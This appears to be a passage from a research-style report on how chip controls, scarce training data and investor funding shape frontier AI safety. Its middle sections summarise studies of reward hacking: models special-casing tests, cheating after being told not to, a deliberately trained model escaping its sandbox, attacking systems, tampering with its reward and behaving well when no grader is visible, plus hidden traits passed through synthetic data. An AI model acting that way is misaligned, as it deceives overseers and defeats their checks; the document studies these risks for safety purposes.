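The record also fits only loosely with the prediction that how careful a developer is depends on how close its rivals are. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a longer lead lets the leader choose more safety. Controls that hold China back should therefore make American developers more careful if Chinese developers are their closest rivals. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are much closer to one another than to Chinese developers, and the controls didn't change that.

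The lead over China is also large compared with the cost of safety. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion in the US would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. At the growth rate above, 2 percent of a developer's compute equals about six days of growth. American developers who cut safety work because of Chinese competition would therefore gain very little time.

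Chinese developers also have close rivals at home. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Ant Group and Alibaba compete with models of the same generation, so the theory predicts that they will do little safety work even if they have no hope of catching OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for safety in December 2025, up from an F in July. These low grades fit the prediction, but they don't show that chip scarcity was the cause, because xAI and Meta had plenty of chips and also got a D.

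A better test may soon be possible. Four Chinese developers appear to have moved to Blackwell chips at different times in 2026, while others stayed on Hopper. If they published their safety budgets, researchers could compare each company's safety spending before and after its chip supply improved, and again after the new rental rule reduces that supply.

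## Is training data running out, and what replaces it?

Developers haven't run out of training data, but their largest source, public web text, grows far more slowly than the compute available to train on it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for initial training grows fourfold each year. This scarcity builds up over years, but a data shock can also be sudden, as when websites block the programs that collect text or a competitor buys a supplier. So far, replacements for this data have cost developers much less than chips have.

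### When will the text run out?

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised), which compares the stock of public human text with the size of the datasets that developers use. It estimates the stock from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

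They then made two adjustments that nearly cancel out. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, but training on it several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much. That leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. At the time of the revision, the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would bring them to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full forecast, which also accounts for how much compute developers will have, is that they will reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if they train small models on extra data.

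The early end of that range has now arrived, with little sign that a shortage of text has stopped progress. The same group had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. That date passed without an apparent shortage, partly because researchers found that well-filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other curated text. The revised forecast is harder to check. Its trend implies datasets of about 24 trillion tokens in 2025. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models that April, but this included text written by AI, and the leading American developers don't publish their figures.

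Private text would help less than its size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this text would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half and would badly violate people's privacy.

### What repeated text is worth

Developers can also train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

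D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes through them after the first, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. D′ replaces D, the amount of data, in the scaling law. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 1 trillion tokens.

| Passes | Equivalent in new text | Value of the last pass compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 trillion tokens | 100% |
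| 2 | 1.97 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 trillion | 85% |
| 8 | 6.59 trillion | 65% |
| 16 | 10.48 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 14.89 trillion | 8% |

The total never exceeds 16 trillion, however many passes a developer makes. The first few passes are almost as useful as new text. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than with 178 billion tokens of new text. They also found that adding computer code could double the effective amount of data, even when the tests involved only ordinary language.

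Extra passes can do harm in practice, which this formula doesn't allow for. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary scaling law instead. In its simplest form the penalty is P · R · N/U, where P is a measured constant and N is the number of parameters. It grows with each extra pass and is larger for large models with little text.

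This changes how a developer should spend its compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested both laws with 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget. Muennighoff's law led to a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while their own law led to one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 17.7 instead of 19.3.

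Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, confirm that a second pass over the same text is worth almost as much as new text (87 to 102 percent). But they find that the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of new ones after about 4 to 10 passes, depending on how much training each parameter gets. Muennighoff's formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

Better training methods can reduce how much text a model needs. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited compute this combination would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method, which already trains on the same text repeatedly. Running several models at once takes more compute, but they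 were able to train a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group and keep 83 percent of the benefit.

Some other reported gains overlap with this one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words, get more out of repeated text than ordinary language models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced that advantage in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, but it disappeared once they trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay. Hiding some words while training an ordinary model still helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

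If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers need to roughly double their training data each year under the usual scaling law. A fivefold saving in data would cover a little over two years of growth, if it holds at the frontier. Kim and colleagues ran their main tests on 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier dataset. Their methods also use much more compute per token of text, so a developer short of both text and chips would gain less from them.

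### Websites that shut out AI

A website can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large public text collections. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text came from sites that fully barred at least one major AI-related crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5 to 7 percent overall and 20 to 33 percent for the largest and best-maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the text in C4, one of the three collections, though most crawlers ignore these terms.

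*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites completely barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. This study counted websites, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted text, so comparing the results doesn't show how fast restrictions grew between the two studies.

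Crawlers can ignore the file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed it, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that crawlers in general obey stricter instructions less often. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can refuse to serve pages to crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, though owners who want visitors may still let them in. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that owners of small sites feel they must choose between allowing AI training and becoming hard to find. It also reports that OpenAI's crawler is both the most often blocked and the most often explicitly allowed.

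These measures have little effect on text that developers already have. FineWeb-Edu is a popular collection of educational web pages, and more than a fifth of its text gathered before 2024 came from sites that now block the crawler that collected it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found no fall in the share of web text that was educational. News is more affected, since 34 percent of news outlets, and 55 percent of those with a reputation for accuracy, blocked OpenAI's crawler. The greatest loss is probably recent, reliable reporting.

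### What copyright costs

US courts haven't settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a permanent library was not. Another federal judge ruled for Meta the same week because the authors suing it hadn't shown enough harm to the market for their books, but warned that many other developers might lose. In a separate case, a US court rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics.

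Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the US, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic said that more than 91 percent of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*). Some who opted out are still suing. The deal covers more than 480,000 works and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies (Moon, 2026, *Judge approves Anthropic's record-breaking $1.5 billion settlement for AI copyright lawsuit*). The settlement doesn't bind other courts, and music publishers are suing Anthropic separately for $3 billion (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*).

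The settlement equals about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which averaged $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. Licences cost less, with Google reportedly paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. OpenAI's deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years.

Text would be very expensive, though, if developers had to pay for all of it at the settlement's rate of about $3,000 a book. At 120,000 tokens a book, that is $25,000 per million tokens, so the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3 model would cost $370 billion, compared with $5.6 million for the chips. But the rate reflects the penalty for piracy much more than the value of the text. Alsup had no objection to buying printed books and scanning them, and at an assumed $20 a copy, the same books would have cost Anthropic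 under $10 million before scanning.

### Synthetic data

Developers can have a model write new training text or rewrite existing text in different words. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $1 million. Paying people to write that much would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time could produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

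Rewriting training text has worked in a frontier model. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot AI compared training ten times on the same factual text with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. The rewritten versions raised the score on a test of factual questions from 23.8 to 28.9 percent. Synthetic data also works well when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, entirely on computer-generated problems and proofs.

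Synthetic data works less well when nothing checks the text. If developers train each model on the output of the previous one, rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually disappear and the writing becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, so synthetic data extends the supply of human text but doesn't fully replace it.

### Paid experts

Developers also pay people to write model answers, rank a model's attempts or set difficult problems in their own field. In 2022, OpenAI described a model with 1.3 billion parameters that it had trained further on answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

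Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. If each task took three hours, 100,000 tasks would cost about $26 million, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in half a day. The method can't supply the trillions of tokens that initial training needs, and it gets harder as models improve, because fewer people can write a better answer than the model or spot its mistakes.

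This market had a supply shock in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale knew what its other customers were training their models to do, and now a competitor owned part of it. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year and now intended to leave. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, and a month later Scale laid off about 14 percent of its staff.

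The developers seem to have recovered quickly. Rival suppliers took on the work, and Google released Gemini 3 five months later. Data suppliers mainly need contractors and software, so a competitor can expand in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. Scale also survived, and in February 2026 it said that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved reinforcement learning (RL) environments, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026).

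### RL environments

An RL environment gives a model a task and a way to score the result, such as a broken program and tests that the repaired program should pass. The model makes several attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to high scores. The training data comes from these attempts, so one task can produce a lot of it. DeepSeek used this method in 2025 to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without showing it any worked solutions.

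Some tasks cost almost nothing to make. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes public projects that collect real software problems, generate tasks from a program's change history, or break working code so that its tests fail. The paper's own task generator needs no AI chips. But building a realistic copy of an accounting system or a hospital's records takes engineers and experts. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. A billion dollars is about a seventh of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025, and far more than the licence deals cost.

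Tasks also stop being useful for training once a model has mastered them. If a model succeeds at every attempt, or fails every one, the scores are all the same and it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore need harder tasks as their models improve. They also struggle to score work such as legal advice or business strategy reliably, and a model may learn to exploit a poor scoring method.

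### Users' conversations

Developers with many customers get data from how people use their products. People's requests show what they want from a model, and their corrections or accepted suggestions show whether it helped. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used such data to train the model that suggests code. It reported in 2025 that the new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 percent more often.

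*More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) gives another example, from the narrow task of predicting which sentences readers will highlight. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on data from a platform's own readers beat the best frontier models of October 2026. Data on readers' own highlights mattered more than labels from a frontier model.

Users' conversations with chatbots cost little to collect, though the free services that attract users cost money. In 2025, Anthropic began training on the conversations of consumers who hadn't opted out, but developers usually exclude business customers' data, which may include the most valuable work. Conversations also rarely come with a correct answer, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

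### The outputs of rival models

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. In 2025, DeepSeek trained an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning from its larger R1 model. The Qwen model then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

Most leading developers forbid competitors from doing this with their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the collection would have cost less than $500,000.

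Distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them move ahead, because the copied answers are only as good as the model that produced them. Developers can also cut off access to their models by banning suspicious accounts, and many already hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy.

### Who gains when data is bought?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that scraped web text gives no developer a lasting advantage, because others can collect it too. Scraping may even have favoured less prominent companies. Longpre and colleagues found that websites holding 26 percent of the text from C4's largest sources barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 4 percent for Meta's.

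Buying data favours large developers. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde now allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licence deals. A dataset also costs the same however many customers the finished model has. Spending $100 million on data would have equalled 1.4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in 2025, but nearly a third of everything MiniMax spent in the first nine months of that year. Small developers therefore have a strong reason to rely on distillation and public data.

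The largest developers can all afford to buy data, so money alone won't give any of them an advantage over the others. The advantage will probably go to those with data that isn't for sale, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT conversations or the data on Google's and Meta's platforms, to the extent that users and the law let them use it.

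## Does scarce data make AI systems harder to make safe?

Scarce data probably makes AI systems somewhat harder to make safe, but nobody knows by how much. The main argument has three steps. First, human text is growing much more slowly than compute, so developers rely more on reinforcement learning (RL). Second, RL strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the developer wanted it. Third, models therefore learn to score well instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. There is good evidence for the second and third steps, but the first is mostly conjecture.

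### How RL teaches models to cheat

A model asked to make a faulty program pass a set of tests can either fix the fault or write code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Both get full marks, so training makes both more likely.

Cheating becomes a bigger problem as tasks get harder. If 45 of a model's 100 attempts at an easy task succeed honestly and 5 succeed by cheating, a tenth of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If only 1 attempt at a harder task succeeds honestly and 5 still succeed by cheating, the share rises to five sixths.

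*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models before and after RL training on reasoning. It uses eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks little more than the format of the answers. The model cheats if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file.

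The RL-trained model cheated more in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could complete honestly. DeepSeek's V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from the same base model mainly through RL, cheated in 13.9 percent. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Two Claude models, also trained partly with RL, never cheated on the standard tasks. On harder versions, all 13 models cheated more, and the two Claude models cheated in 1.2 and 1.8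 percent of runs.

Models also cheat without RL. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a model trained to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. It partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that frontier models game simple tasks they were not specifically trained on. More text would therefore not remove the problem, even if it let developers do less RL.

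### How often do current models cheat?

Models often cheat even when they can tell that users don't want them to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked about them, then used them anyway. In one test, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts. Asking it not to reward hack reduced this only to 70 percent, and asking it to use methods the task's designer intended raised it to 95 percent.

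The table gives later results from Rogero's survey; *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report published with the model); and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which covers tests by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Model | How often it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early version of a coding test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried in about 80% of attempts |
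| Cursor, review of 731 coding runs | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% of successful solutions were copied |
| Anthropic, impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| Anthropic, impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
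| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, but rates within Gray Swan's test vary widely. All four companies use RL, so the amount of cheating seems to depend a lot on how they use it. OpenAI's results also changed quickly. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its set of software tasks, yet a later OpenAI model did best in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI warns that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

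### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Training a model on cheats could teach it to seek high scores by any means, which would be more dangerous than the nuisance of a model that only wrote bad code to pass tests.

For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model at Anthropic on 80 real RL environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get the answers. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, so ordinary safety checks could easily miss the problem.

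This training run was deliberately bad, and a normal one would contain a much smaller proportion of flawed environments. But smaller experiments have had similar results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) introduced a simple open-source environment and found that learning to cheat in it made models misbehave in other tests too. Secure environments reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed so that cheating doesn't teach it to break rules.

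Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied what a model does when people want one thing and the grader rewards another (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). According to Rogero, they found that OpenAI's o3 favoured the grader, and more strongly as training went on.

The link to real incidents is weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside computer systems during security tests in 2026, and that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem. But Anthropic investigated four of its own incidents and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning involved, in which a model dismissed signs that the systems it was attacking were real. This kind of reasoning appeared in RL runs but didn't become more common as training continued, and adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced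 it. RL can therefore make models safer or less safe, depending on what developers reward.

### Did scarcity cause the shift to RL?

The main objection is that developers would have adopted RL anyway, because it works. Even with unlimited text, they would want gains like DeepSeek's in mathematics just as much. The timing also fits poorly with scarcity, since reasoning models spread in late 2024 and 2025, several years before the median forecast for running out of text. Developers also used RL most in mathematics and coding, where programs can check answers, rather than in the subjects with the least text.

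Scarcity could still matter before the text runs out. If each extra dollar spent on initial training improves the model less because good new text is hard to find, RL becomes a better use of the money. Suppose a developer devotes 50 percent of its training compute to RL, but would devote only 40 percent if text were unlimited. Scarcity then accounts for a fifth of its RL compute, and RL's success accounts for the rest.

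An experiment could estimate those two percentages. Researchers would give two groups of models the same compute but different amounts of text, then find the split between initial training and RL that worked best for each group. The more RL the group with less text needed compared with the other group, the more important a cause scarcity would be.

Developers' own records would also help. If scarcity is driving the shift to RL, a company that gained a large new collection of text, or lost one in a licence dispute, might change its RL budget soon afterwards. If it didn't, the success of RL would be the better explanation for the shift. Until someone does this work, it seems reasonable to treat scarcity as a minor cause so far, though it could become a larger one as the supply of new text falls further behind demand.

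### Does safety filtering cost too much text?

Developers can make a model less dangerous by removing some information from its training data, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. If text is scarce, they may be less willing to remove any.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested such a filter on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter used simple rules to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples to select which to remove. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats didn't restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

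Protein models show a similar pattern. The developers of ESM3-open left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse at predicting them in other proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Users can train an open model further to recover the lost ability, so the safeguard's strength depends partly on how much compute that takes.

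Losing the filtered text does little harm to a general model. If a filter removed 5 percent of the training data, the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law would rise by less than 2 percent, and another pass over the remaining text would make up for much of that. Filtering does more harm in biology, where useful and dangerous documents overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the drawbacks, and notes that filtering works better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours.

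Developers can filter out dangerous knowledge while losing less useful data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Another method confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before release and keep the full version for trusted users. With methods like these, scarce data is a weak reason to skip filtering.

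### Can synthetic data pass on hidden traits?

Training a model on synthetic data can pass on the habits of the model that generated it, as well as its knowledge. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the data has nothing to do with the habit, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers, which never mention cats, sometimes develops the same obsession.

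*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect in seven new tasks. Both harmless preferences and misaligned behaviour can pass to a student model this way. Removing every visible reference to the trait doesn't reliably stop the transfer, which can also survive faithful paraphrasing, according to work cited in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026).

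Researchers disagree about when a student model picks up a teacher model's traits through subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only with low-rank training, which saves computing resources by restricting how the model's parameters can change, and says it works mainly when teacher and student start as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs. In some of its experiments, though, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than finished text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models when the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

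The risk is therefore probably greatest when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a closely related model. A rival that trains on answers copied from a public service usually starts with a different model and sees only the finished text. None of these experiments shows that a dangerous hidden trait has spread through a frontier developer's synthetic data.

However, a visible flaw has spread from one model to others. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give a model a nerdy personality and accidentally rewarded it for mentioning goblins. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs to train new models, which mentioned goblins too. This was harmless and easy to notice, but a subtler flaw in a reward could spread the same way.

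### Data that developers can check

Scarcity can also improve safety, because a developer can inspect data it buys more easily than data it collects from the web. A company that buys 10,000 RL tasks can find out who made each one, try to exploit it and send back the bad ones, but nobody can read billions of web pages.

Thaman made tasks harder to exploit by protecting the scoring files and verifying each step. Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate barely changed. Thaman tested finished models, but the results on secure environments in *Shallow Beliefs* suggest that better tasks help during training too. Bought data could even be safer than the web text it replaces if developers pay to have it checked.

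### When the need grows faster than the budget

By spring 2026, Anthropic was making reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). People had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and they sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. In February the company had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changing its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

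Suppose a developer makes 1,000 environments a month, 10 percent of them have flaws, and its reviewers catch 90 percent of the flawed ones. Ten flawed environments reach training each month. If a shortage of text leads the developer to make 2,000 a month with the same reviewers, who can check only 1,000, they catch 90 of the 200 flawed environments. The other 110 reach training, eleven times as many as before.

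The developer's safety spending hasn't changed, but it now spends more on environments, so safety's share of its spending has fallen. Doubling the number of reviewers would still let 20 flawed environments through, so keeping the number at ten would take more than double the review budget. The data shortage doesn't provide that money, so the developer has to notice the extra risk and decide to pay for more review. Anthropic did so only after its checks had fallen behind.

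## What happens to safety when investors' money floods in or threatens to leave?

When investors put more money into a frontier developer, it can afford more safety research and longer delays. But its rivals can too, and much of the money comes with contracts that the developer can pay for only by growing fast. When investors hold back, managers want projects that earn money soon, and most safety research doesn't. Anthropic weakened a safety promise while money was plentiful, and OpenAI asked its staff for quicker returns when money became harder to raise.

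### How developers raise money

Equity is the safest money for a developer because the company never has to repay the investors who buy its shares. It has to repay loans on schedule, whether or not its models sell. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and is now converting them into nonvoting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

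Some of the largest investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, $5 billion at a time, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones (Mint's *Explained*). UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Google and AMD also tie part of their funding to chip leases or to bringing their equipment into use. This money depends on Anthropic adding compute, so hiring more safety researchers wouldn't release any of it.

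Broadcom goes further and guarantees some of Anthropic's debts. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and if the sale raises less than 72.5 percent of the debt, Broadcom pays the difference up to that level. If Anthropic still owed $60 billion and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

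### What Anthropic raised and what it owes

In November 2026 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever. The company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company (Hindustan Times). Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, according to Asianet Newsable. All seven supply Anthropic or its suppliers, so some of their investment will return to them as revenue.

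Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. This ratio overstates the burden, because the payments run until 2045 and revenue has been growing fast. A better test is the roughly $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

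Anthropic could make those payments even if it had no customers. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, and the two share sales added about $105 billion. Later payments will be harder to meet. Tom's Hardware estimates that, once suppliers deliver the capacity, Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, about one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

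Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these deals. An earlier draft of its prospectus put planned spending at $518 billion or more, and Anthropic had to pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion by April 2036, and Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less. Its customers have more freedom, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

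Contracts like these make a moderate fall in revenue much more serious. Suppose a developer earns $15 billion a year and owes $10 billion for compute, leaving $5 billion for staff, data, testing and everything else. If revenue falls by about a quarter, to $11 billion, the money left after paying for compute falls by 80 percent, to $1 billion.

However, the developer still has the chips, so if customers use less of its compute, researchers can use the rest at no extra cost. A fall in demand can therefore leave a developer with plenty of chips and little cash, the reverse of Anthropic's situation in 2026.

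Some of Anthropic's borrowing also becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. Anthropic can cover part of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom at 9 percent interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent, which would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, so $1 billion of notes would buy almost $1.2 billion of shares. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

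### OpenAI's harder search for money

OpenAI has similar commitments, less revenue and much larger losses. The table draws on the sources above and on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) and NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

| Late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
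|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Funds at the end of September | $146.6 billion, including bank credit | more than $130 billion |
| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | about $750 billion, to 2030 |
| Latest fundraising | $107.3 billion | $11 billion of a planned $20 billion |

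In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It also moved its IPO from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target.

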